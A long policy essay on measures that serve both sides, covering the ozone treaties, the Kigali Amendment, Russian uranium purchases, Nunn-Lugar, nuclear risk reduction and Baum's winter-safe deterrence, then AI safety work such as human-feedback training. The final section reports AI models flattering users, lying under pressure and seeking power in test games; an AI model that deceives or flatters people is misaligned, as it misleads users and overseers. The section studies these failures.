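The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions for industrialized countries, but not for China or India. Sunstein explains its failure, like the Montreal Protocol's success, by how countries weighed their own costs and benefits. Influential studies suggested that the United States would lose by complying even if every other party complied, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

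Barrett puts more weight on how Kyoto worked. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could insist on a looser limit for that period before agreeing to take part. Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30 percentage points above its target, and nobody punished it. Kyoto's limits also lasted only five years, whereas Montreal's cuts were permanent.

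The two explanations fit different countries. Sunstein's account is more convincing for the United States, which didn't need a trade threat to want the Montreal Protocol. But it can't explain why countries with little to gain also joined. The trade rules and the fund explain that better. Barrett himself calls the starting conditions for ozone "unusually favourable". The companies that made the harmful chemicals were also the best placed to make the substitutes, whereas most coal companies are not the best placed to make substitutes for coal.

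Copying the Montreal Protocol's trade rules for carbon dioxide would also be difficult. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but making two identical steel beams may have released very different amounts of carbon dioxide. In 2026, the European Union began applying a carbon charge to imports such as steel and cement, based on the emissions from making them. This charge protects European factories from untaxed competitors, but, as Barrett points out, it does much less to stop a country from benefiting from other countries' emissions cuts without making its own.

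### The ozone layer today

Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the substances that the Montreal Protocol bans. The ozone hole over Antarctica still opens every year because CFCs last for decades in the air. Its size depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong ring of polar winds, and reported that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine levels had been as high as in 2000.

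The long-term forecast is better evidence than any single year's data. WMO, citing a 2022 assessment, expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

The protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because negotiators expected these uses to decline and to leak very little. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research that found these uses grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% of the material escapes, compared with the 0.5% negotiators had assumed. The leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

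The Montreal Protocol has also helped the climate, since CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Barrett cites an estimate that by 2007 it had already cut greenhouse emissions four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol was meant to. Hardly any of the governments that joined in the 1980s did so to protect the climate.

### The Kigali Amendment

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm the ozone layer but can warm the climate thousands of times as much as carbon dioxide, tonne for tonne. In 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the protocol's members agreed to phase these down as well. Rich countries must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036, and developing countries must cut them by 80% to 85% about a decade later. According to WMO, 164 parties have ratified the amendment, and it should avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century. Some of that warming would have been avoided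 anyway, because the European Union and several other governments had their own limits on HFCs.

American chemical companies supported the amendment for much the same reason DuPont had supported the original treaty. They held patents on the next generation of refrigerants and wanted to sell them abroad. From 2033, the amendment also restricts HFC trade with countries that haven't joined, so American manufacturers could have lost their export markets if the United States had stayed out. In 2020, Congress passed and President Trump signed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which requires an 85% cut in HFC supply by 2036. Ratifying the amendment therefore added few new obligations at home. The Senate approved ratification in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favor.

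The industry's support has outlasted the government's. In 2026 the EPA relaxed a 2023 rule that had set deadlines for new equipment to stop using the most warming HFCs. Gray (2026) reports in *EPA Final Rule’s Impact on R-410A Deadlines* that officials presented the change as relief for businesses, but industry associations warned that it would disrupt refrigerant demand and food retailers' plans to switch. The 2020 law still cuts the total supply in steps, so if equipment changes more slowly, buyers will compete for less refrigerant. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA’s HFC delay tests Trump’s made in America agenda*, describes a backlash from American manufacturers over the delay for grocery refrigerators.

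Trade groups for contractors and distributors sued in June, and one called the change "legally flawed, economically reckless" (Slone, *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*, 2026). Eighteen states, Washington, D.C. and New York City sued in July (SEJ, *States, NYC Sue EPA For Relaxing Climate Rule Over Hydrofluorocarbons*, 2026). The industry is divided, though, and one company, Alta Refrigeration, sued because it thought the EPA hadn't relaxed the rules enough (McKenna, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*, 2026).

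The law looks more secure than the deadlines. In June the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to how the EPA carries it out, as Kurt (2026) reports in *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*. Companies that have paid for new factories and training have a strong reason to defend a rule, but they can't guarantee that a new administration will keep it.

### Buying the uranium from Russian warheads

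When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left behind hundreds of tonnes of highly enriched uranium, much of it poorly guarded. Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that the United States buy it. Russia needed foreign currency and work for its nuclear scientists. The United States wanted to keep the uranium from thieves and from any future Russian government that might put it back into weapons.

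Under a 1993 agreement, Russia mixed weapons uranium with a much weaker grade until it was suitable for power plants. Weapons uranium is about 90% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, while reactor fuel is usually 3% to 5%. Each tonne therefore made about 29 tonnes of fuel material. By the last shipment in December 2013, Russia had diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, which officials describe as the equivalent of 20,000 warheads. That figure assumes 25 kilograms per warhead and isn't a count of weapons dismantled.

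Russia earned about $17 billion, or roughly $850,000 per warhead equivalent. American electricity companies paid most of this by buying the fuel, which supplied about a tenth of US electricity while the program ran. Few measures have met the fourth condition so well, because Russia could sell the uranium as fuel only by diluting it, and so couldn't both collect the payment and keep the weapons material.

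Commercial problems nearly ended the deal. The value of reactor fuel comes partly from the raw uranium and partly from the work of enriching it. The American buyer, the United States Enrichment Corporation, paid Russia for the enrichment but left it with an equivalent amount of raw uranium to sell. Russia had trouble selling all of it because the market was weak and American uranium miners had already won limits on imports from the former Soviet Union. Russia suspended deliveries in 1998 and resumed them after Western companies agreed to buy raw uranium and the US government paid $325 million for the backlog.

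Congress had meanwhile arranged to privatize the corporation, whose own enrichment plants competed with every Russian shipment. Stiglitz, who opposed the sale while he was in government, warned that a private owner would have a financial reason to keep Russian uranium out, even though the contract served both countries.

The corporation closed its last enrichment plant in 2013. The plant's technology was old and used a lot of electricity, so it might have closed even without Russian competition, but years of supply from warheads had also weakened the case for building a replacement. Russian companies kept selling ordinary enriched uranium after the program ended, and in the early 2020s they supplied about a quarter of what American reactors used. The program had lowered one risk but contributed to this dependence, which became a security problem after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.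 Congress banned the imports in 2024 but allowed exceptions until 2028, because other suppliers couldn't immediately fill the gap.

### Paying to dismantle Soviet weapons

The United States also paid for work that produced nothing to sell. In 1991, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its budget on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. They argued that this was a cheap way to protect American security.

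The Nunn-Lugar program helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the nuclear weapons on their territory by the end of 1996. By 2013 it had helped deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles, 155 bombers and 33 missile submarines. It also paid for fences, alarms and better storage at nuclear sites.

Russia's interest faded as its finances recovered. In 2012 it said it wouldn't renew the agreement on the existing terms, which gave American inspectors access to sensitive sites and protected American contractors from liability. The agreement expired in 2013. Some work continued under a narrower arrangement, but Russia ended most of the remaining cooperation on nuclear security in late 2014. The submarines had been permanently destroyed, but the alarms and fences would keep working only if Russia maintained them.

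### What payments can go wrong

Payment often goes to people who would have acted without it. Suppose a government pays 100 factories $1 million each to close, and 60 were about to close anyway. Each additional closure then costs $2.5 million. Similarly, many countries might have cut CFCs without the Montreal Protocol, since they cut them earlier and further than it required. Sunstein notes that they may have done so partly because they expected the treaty. Some members of Congress made a similar complaint about Nunn-Lugar, arguing that American money for scrapping old submarines let Russia spend more on new ones. This is hard to rule out, but Russia was so short of money in the early 1990s that much of the scrapping would probably have waited for years without American help.

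Paying a government to stop something dangerous may also encourage others to start doing it, or lead the same government to ask to be paid again. In 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program in return for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and a promise of two power reactors. The agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The freeze held back its plutonium production for about eight years but didn't remove its interest in having the bomb.

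Ukraine's case set a less dangerous precedent, because it had inherited its weapons and no other country could acquire weapons that way in order to be paid. The Multilateral Fund doesn't pay to convert factories for ozone-depleting chemicals if they were built after July 1995, so nobody can profit by building one and then offering to close it.

Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism was less carefully designed. It let rich countries meet part of their limits by buying credits for emission cuts in developing countries. Some of the most profitable credits came from destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making a common refrigerant. Each tonne counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A factory that produced 3 tonnes of the gas with every 100 tonnes of refrigerant could therefore earn 35,100 credits by destroying those 3 tonnes, worth €351,000 at €10 per credit.

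Barrett, citing the legal scholar Michael Wara, reports that factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more refrigerant just to have more waste gas to destroy. Wara estimated that controlling the gas directly would have cost less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion, so buyers were paying about 47 times what the work cost.

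Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found in 2015 that Russian plants in a related Kyoto scheme increased their production of waste gases to record levels once they could earn credits for destroying more of them. The European Union had stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013. The Kigali Amendment now requires countries to destroy the gas as far as practicable, and the Multilateral Fund can help developing countries pay for this. Because the Fund covers the cost of destroying the gas, not the market value of the avoided emissions, a factory has much less to gain by producing extra waste.

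## Lowering nuclear risk while states keep their deterrent

The United States helped pay to destroy weapons that Russia and its neighbors no longer wanted or could no longer afford. Nuclear-armed states want to keep most of the weapons that remain, so advocates also need measures that make nuclear war less likely without eliminating those weapons.

### Why states resist deep cuts

Deterrence works only if enough weapons would survive an enemy's first strike to do terrible damage in return. If a surprise attack destroyed 90% of a state's weapons, a state with 1,000 could strike back with 100, but a state with 50 would have five left, and missile defenses might stop some of those. Small arsenals also make cheating more rewarding. A rival that secretly keeps 20 extra weapons gains little when both sides have 1,000, but triples its force when both have ten.

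Analysts disagree about how many weapons are enough for deterrence. Baum (2015), in *Winter-Safe Deterrence*, found estimates from ten survivable weapons to 1,700, with most between about 100 and 500. Governments also value nuclear weapons for status, and because they let a state with weak conventional (non-nuclear) forces stand up to a stronger one. Baum thinks Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia depend too heavily on nuclear deterrence to accept any new arrangement that leaves them insecure.

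Even so, states that threaten each other share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants. A launch caused by a faulty radar, a rogue officer or a misread message would be a disaster for the country that fires as well as for its target. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin built a theory of arms control on this shared interest in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined arms control to include any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, limits the damage if war comes, or lowers the cost of being prepared, whether or not it removes any weapons.

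A nuclear war could start because each side fears the other is about to attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government expects to lose 100 units if the enemy strikes first, but only 60 if it strikes first itself, because it would destroy many enemy missiles on the ground. It then has a reason to strike once it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 60%. If the enemy protects its missiles so well that the government would still lose 95 units by striking first, the threshold rises to 95%. Each side is therefore safer when the other's weapons are hard to destroy, even though neither has disarmed.

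### Hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government needed about twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. A second, tougher message arrived before the White House had answered. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. The line carried text, which gave each side time to translate and think.

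The hotline between Washington and Moscow lowered the risk of war through misunderstanding. It gave each state a way to explain its actions quickly, at little cost and without giving up any military strength. The best early evidence comes from the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft toward the ship and used the line to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders could otherwise have mistaken the flight for American entry into the war. Leaders used the line for its intended purpose, though nobody can show that the Soviets would have misread the flight without it, or that a wider war would have followed.

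A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. American officials have said that China is wary of such links because safer encounters might encourage American ships and planes to operate closer to its coast.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's willingness to negotiate suggests that it now sees more benefit in such channels. No one can judge how useful the new one is until a crisis tests whether China answers.

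### Locks and safety reviews

In 1960, members of Congress who toured NATO bases found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, sometimes guarded by a single American sentry. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered code-operated locks for the weapons in Europe. The locks gave the president firmer control over weapons on foreign soil and reduced the risk that an ally, a thief or a disobedient officer would use one. American officials also publicized the locks, hoping the Soviet Union would copy them, because locks on Soviet missiles would protect Americans too.

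Some commanders disliked the locks because a lost code or a broken radio link could stop them from firing when ordered. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later claimed that the Air Force avoided this problem for years by setting the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force denied it. If Blair was right, the locks were installed but gave very little protection, so the measure failed the fourth condition, that the risk-reducing part survives.

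The safety record is weak evidence of how well the locks work, because there was no known unauthorized nuclear attack before 1962 and there has been none since. The stronger evidence is that someone who steals a locked weapon can't readily set it off.

False alarms provide clearer evidence for safety reviews. In November 1979, test data got into the live computers of the US early-warning system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites and found no sign of one. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced more reports of incoming missiles. After investigators traced both faults, the warning command moved its testing to a separate facility and changed its routine messages so that a failing chip was less likely to produce a false warning.

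A review can also find dangers before they cause an alarm. In 1990, after weapons scientists warned that a fire could scatter plutonium from a missile carried by bombers on alert, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had the missile taken off the planes. In 2021, Congress ordered a new independent review of US nuclear weapons, command systems and warning systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which Sam Nunn co-founded, had campaigned for such a review and wants other nuclear-armed states to conduct their own. Most findings stay secret, so outsiders can rarely tell how much these reviews achieve.

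These reviews suit a military well because they reveal faults in forces it depends on and require no agreement with a rival. It is much harder to persuade a military to adopt a measure that also slows an intended launch, such as storing warheads away from their missiles. Separate storage would lower the risk of an accident more than any lock could, but commanders fear that an enemy would strike before they could reassemble the weapons.

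### Human control of launch decisions

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made that commitment in 2022, but China had not. The statement was meant to lower the risk that an automated system would start a war in response to a false warning. Both leaders gave up very little by making it, since neither appeared to want to hand such a decision to a computer, and each gained some reassurance about the other.

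There is little evidence that the statement has lowered nuclear risk. It included no inspections, and effective ones would be hard to design because a government could change its software after the inspectors left. The commitment to human control also covers only the final decision. A president who has ten minutes to respond to an attack, and sees only a summary written by an AI system, formally controls the decision but may have no way to question the summary. If neither country was planning to automate its launches, the statement has changed nothing so far. It could matter more later, if faster missiles leave leaders less time and make automation more tempting.

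Xi and President Trump extended the idea in November 2026 by agreeing that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

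### Arms control after New START

Limits on weapons can also serve both sides. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and let each inspect the other's bases. Both militaries could then plan for the forces they knew about instead of the worst case, which saved money and made sudden buildups less likely. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

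New START expired in February 2026. Trump turned down President Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to its main limits while the United States and Russia worked out a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries were not talking and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

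The US government wants the next arms control agreement to include China. China has long refused formal talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. A third rival also makes it harder to agree on limits. Suppose American planners insist on at least as many warheads as Russia and China combined, while Russian planners insist on at least as many as the United States. Both demands can be met only if China has none. The Arms Control Association proposes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces. A freeze would offer the least to China because it would preserve the American and Russian lead.

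Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on November 19, 2026, where they declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had made the same vow in 1985 (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026). The declaration set no timetable, and Putin said that it would not force countries to comply (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The three leaders thus endorsed Schelling and Halperin's premise without agreeing to change what their forces can do. The five largest nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue since 2010, but the Arms Control Association says that it has produced no tangible results on arms control. A new dialogue will add something only if it leads to specific measures, such as advance notice of missile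 tests.

### Nuclear winter and the 50-weapon limit

Hotlines and locks make a nuclear war less likely but don't limit its effects. To keep such a war from ruining the whole world, Baum proposed "winter-safe deterrence" in 2015, meaning military force that meets the deterrence goals of nuclear-armed states without risking a catastrophic nuclear winter. He called this a win-win because states would keep their security and everyone would avoid that risk.

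A nuclear winter would last for years because the hottest fires could carry soot from burning cities into the stratosphere, above the clouds, where rain can't wash it out. The soot would take ten to twenty years to settle. Besides cooling the ground, it would reduce rainfall and heat the stratosphere, which would destroy ozone and let in more ultraviolet light. Baum relied on these estimates from climate models:

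| War | Soot in the upper atmosphere | Fall in global temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons, India and Pakistan | 5 million tonnes | 1.25°C |
| About 1,200 weapons, United States and Russia | 50 million tonnes | 4°C |
| About 4,000 weapons, United States and Russia | 150 million tonnes | 8°C |

Even the smallest of these wars could cut harvests in China and the American Midwest by 10% to 30%. According to one analysis that Baum cites, two billion people would be at risk of starvation, most of them already malnourished. For comparison, the eruption of Mount Tambora in 1815 cooled the world by about 0.5°C and caused serious food shortages.

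Baum proposed a worldwide limit of about 50 Hiroshima-sized weapons, half the number in the hypothetical India-Pakistan war. There were some 16,000 nuclear weapons at the time, so states would have had to give up 99.7% of them. Researchers knew very little about how societies would cope with failed harvests, disease and further wars. Baum argued that the possible loss was large enough to justify a cautious limit, though he didn't claim that a war with 51 weapons would end civilization. Under his proposal, governments could raise the limit if later research showed that this was safe.

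### The search for other deterrents

A worldwide total of fifty nuclear weapons would leave each nuclear-armed state with five or six, fewer than even the lowest estimate of what deterrence requires. Baum therefore looked for other weapons that could help deter attack. A good substitute would threaten something the enemy values, survive a first strike, and remain effective after its owner announced it. It would also have to do only local damage, and ideally it would not spread to more countries or upset the balance of power.

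Most candidate deterrents failed at least one test. Conventional forces cause damage slowly, and states with weak armies would be worse off relying on them. Fast conventional missiles can destroy a chosen target anywhere within an hour, but they may look like nuclear missiles on radar and so could set off the war they are meant to prevent. A cyberattack exploits a flaw that the victim can fix once it knows about it, so a state can't announce the threat without weakening it.

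Baum found more promise in nuclear weapons designed to do damage from high altitude without setting cities on fire. Some would disable electrical equipment over a wide area, while others would kill with radiation. He also suggested non-contagious biological weapons, since they would not start a pandemic. He called all of these conclusions tentative and told governments not to act on them without much more study.

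### The objections and Baum's replies

Critics responded mostly to the biological suggestion. In *The winter-safe deterrence debate*, a 2015 exchange hosted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Koblentz, Furmanski and colleagues pointed out that the plan would breach the Biological Weapons Convention. This treaty, in force since 1975, bans all biological weapons, contagious or not. In 2015 it had 170 members, including every nuclear-armed state except Israel. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, one of the five critics, thought the plan would undo more than 40 years of work on a norm against these weapons.

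The critics also doubted that the substitute would deter anyone. To deter an enemy, a state has to threaten certain and unbearable damage, but the effects of biological weapons are unpredictable, and a prepared country can protect its people. Gregory Koblentz added that a state has to reveal a deterrent for the threat to work, but has to keep biological weapons secret to stop its enemy from preparing.

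Several critics expected the plan to harm disarmament. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked why North Korea would give up its nuclear weapons while stronger countries were building biological ones. Gigi Kwik Gronvall argued that governments would never simply swap one weapon for another, and that adding a new weapon of mass destruction would do nothing about existing nuclear weapons. Foreign Policy In Focus' *What if nuclear war no longer resulted in nuclear winter* rejected Baum's starting point and argued that no one has to accommodate the security goals of nuclear-armed states.

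Baum replied that he too would prefer states to stop threatening mass destruction altogether, and called winter-safe deterrence "a second-best solution" in case they refused. He noted that the United States was already shifting some of its deterrence from nuclear to conventional weapons, and that few people objected to this. He said he would accept damage to the treaty if that were the only way to avoid a global catastrophe, unless the damage could itself lead to one.

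Defending the plan as second best is reasonable in principle. If states won't disarm, letting them keep a safer deterrent could save many lives. But this defense works only if states are more willing to accept the plan than to disarm, and Baum had little evidence that they were. He eventually gave way on the reliability of biological weapons, writing in *Debate Page*, his record of the controversy, that the discussion had produced several reasons why they are "not so promising after all". He regretted that so few experts had examined the rest of the proposal.

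### Why the design failed

No nuclear-armed state has adopted the plan, and the adoption condition helps explain why. A hotline or a lock gives a government something it wants for itself. Winter-safe deterrence offered at best the same security as before, and it required new weapons, new doctrine and a huge cut in the old arsenal. Its only gain was a lower risk of nuclear winter, so it could appeal only to leaders who already took that risk seriously. Baum acknowledged that the plan had to be politically acceptable, but he focused on technical questions because he thought he could say more about them.

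Baum used deterrence theory and official documents, including American, Russian and Chinese ones, to infer what states wanted. Those documents explain what the weapons are for, but not what a defense ministry would accept in exchange for them. Baum also got comments on a draft from the audience at an expert meeting of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all of which have nuclear weapons. Those comments are useful, but they don't replace asking officials which substitutes they would consider. Brett Edwards, another critic in the exchange, asked whether the idea appealed to anyone who worked in nuclear security.

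Martin Furmanski noted that when the United States had a biological weapons program, only the branch of the armed forces that ran it was enthusiastic about it. The Soviet military also considered such weapons unreliable. Consulting a few retired officers before publication would probably have ruled out biological weapons as an option.

The plan would also have given the nuclear-armed states an alternative deterrent while removing a ban that protects the other members of the Biological Weapons Convention. Those members had no reason to agree. The plan also fails the sixth condition, that no other catastrophic risk should rise. Baum warns in his own paper that work on non-contagious weapons might lead states to develop contagious ones, and a pandemic could be as catastrophic as a nuclear winter.

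Baum briefly mentions a more promising idea, which is to prepare for a nuclear winter by stockpiling food or developing ways to grow it with little sunlight. A government would have its own reason to feed its citizens, the same supplies would help after a large volcanic eruption, and the preparations would not weaken any treaty. However, enough food for several bad years would be expensive, and a country that fed only its own people would leave most of the global risk in place.

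### What later research says about nuclear winter

The case for a limit like Baum's depends on how much soot would reach the stratosphere, and scientists have disagreed about this more sharply since 2015. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay too low to cause a nuclear winter. University scientists replied that the simulation had assumed too little burnable material. In 2022, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that famine could kill more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. They started from assumed amounts of soot, so their result doesn't settle the dispute about the fires.

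*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025) finds that since the 1980s, scientists' views on whether nuclear war would cause severe cooling have mostly divided by employer. Those at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict it, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons affects their judgment, but also says that neither side has been politically neutral. The division isn't complete, since a 2020 study by Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory, found that the outcome depends heavily on how much fuel there is to burn, and that enough fuel would cause global cooling that lasts for years.

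Congress requested the National Academies' independent assessment, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee reviewed existing research and did no modeling of its own. It traced the effects from explosions to fires, smoke, climate, crops and society. Uncertainty builds at every step, and the committee found it greatest for the fires and for how people would respond. For example, modern cities contain different materials from those that burned in the Second World War, and nobody knows how well rubble burns.

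The committee didn't estimate how likely a nuclear winter is or name a safe number of weapons. It proposed that future studies use four standard cases, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, and that different teams model the same cases and compare their results. It also found that a state would be more likely to use about half of its arsenal in a war than all of it. If so, a world that could safely withstand 50 explosions could have about 100 weapons. That is twice Baum's limit but less than 1% of the roughly 12,000 weapons that exist today.

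Baum treats this uncertainty as a reason for very small arsenals, since the worst case could be permanent. A defense ministry can treat it as a reason to wait, because the drawbacks of giving up weapons are certain and the benefits are not. Better evidence could change the ministry's decision without any appeal to future generations. Sagan argued in the 1980s that soot from burning enemy cities could ruin the attacker's own harvests even if the enemy never fired back. A UN scientific panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war. If the panel can show how much soot such fires would produce, military planners may have to consider that their own first strike could cause famine at home.

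## AI safety work that companies want for commercial reasons

It is easier to persuade an AI company that safer AI serves its interests than to persuade a defense ministry that a safer arsenal does, because the company's customers already want systems that follow instructions. A law firm won't keep paying for a program that invents court cases, and a software company won't keep paying for one that deletes its files. Work on making AI do what people intend, which researchers call alignment, can therefore raise sales. The extra revenue is part of *g* in the adoption condition.

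However, a company will pay for profitable work without any outside encouragement, and its customers can reward only the good behavior they can see.

### How human feedback became a product

Early language models learned to predict the next word in text from the internet. Such a model might answer a question with more questions, because web pages often list questions together. Programmers couldn't fix this with a formula, since nobody can write down exactly what makes an answer helpful.

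Safety researchers had already worked on a version of that problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without defining a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict those choices, and the robot practiced until the reward model gave it high scores. The person made about 900 choices in less than an hour.

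OpenAI then applied the idea to its language model GPT-3, as it reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They also ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

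The contractors preferred answers from a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred the one trained this way about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the original's prompt included examples of good answers.

The extra training made the product much better and took less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3. The test prompts came from users of OpenAI's own service, so the result is good evidence about what customers want but weaker evidence about how a much more powerful system would behave. OpenAI made the trained models its default in January 2022 and used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released that November.

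Some critics think reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did harm by making AI profitable sooner. Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that the effect on the pace of AI was small, partly because imitating good answers works nearly as well. But if a close substitute was available, RLHF also deserves less credit as a safety measure, because companies would soon have had fairly obedient models without it.

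### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the performance or money that a developer gives up to make a system safer. In money terms:

alignment tax = profit without the safety work − profit with it

Suppose a product would earn $100 million without training from human feedback and $130 million with it, and the training costs $5 million. The tax is then $100 million − ($130 million − $5 million), or −$25 million. Because the tax is negative, the adoption condition holds even for a company that cares nothing about catastrophe.

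OpenAI's researchers at first found a positive tax, because their trained models did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of the original training text back in removed much of the loss. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported that human feedback lowered small models' scores on standard tests, while larger models did as well as before or better.

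The claim that the tax is negative is therefore well supported for training that makes an assistant more useful, but it doesn't apply to everything a safety team might want. A company that spends two extra months looking for hidden faults before a release loses two months of sales, and if the search finds nothing, the customer gets the same product later.

### How much safety comes with ordinary progress

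The third condition for a good win-win measure is that it would not happen anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested a similar question, whether models score better on safety tests simply because they are more capable.

They gave 26 chat models a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, and combined the results into one capability score. They weighted the tests so that the score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71%. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed. On every safety test, a higher score means safer behavior.

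| Safety test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power or doing harm in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |

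For comparison, students' scores on the mathematics sections of the two main US college entrance exams have a correlation of 81.5%. Scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA are thus about as strongly correlated with general ability as scores on one of these mathematics sections are with scores on the other. A company that builds a larger model can expect it to do better on both benchmarks without any safety work, and can then advertise the gain as safety progress. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

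One objection that applies directly to human feedback is that if developers reduce human values to what people prefer when they ask for code or summaries, alignment becomes "business alignment", and the tests measure how well a model does office work.

All 26 models had already gone through some training to follow instructions, so comparing them can't show how much that training adds, and the correlations don't show that human feedback was useless. Companies with more computing power may also spend more on safety. But the results help an advocate decide where to spend additional money. Suppose a foundation has $1 million for research on either factual accuracy or sycophancy. Companies will probably improve accuracy as they improve everything else, so a grant for accuracy would replace some of their own spending. In the study, more capable models were more sycophantic, so a grant to reduce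 sycophancy is much more likely to add to what companies would do anyway.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a later test by some of the same researchers, separates accuracy from honesty, which TruthfulQA had mixed together. It first uses a neutral question to find out what a model believes, then puts the model under pressure to say something else, for instance by telling it to act as a company's publicist. A model that contradicts its own earlier answer is counted as dishonest, whether or not that answer was correct. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Companies were already improving accuracy because it helps sell their models, but this was not also making the models more honest under pressure.

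### Failures that customers notice

Some failures drive customers away, and companies usually correct these quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that many complained, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that users in small trials had seemed to like the new version. Customer demand therefore helped cause the problem as well as fix it, and milder flattery might have pleased users indefinitely.

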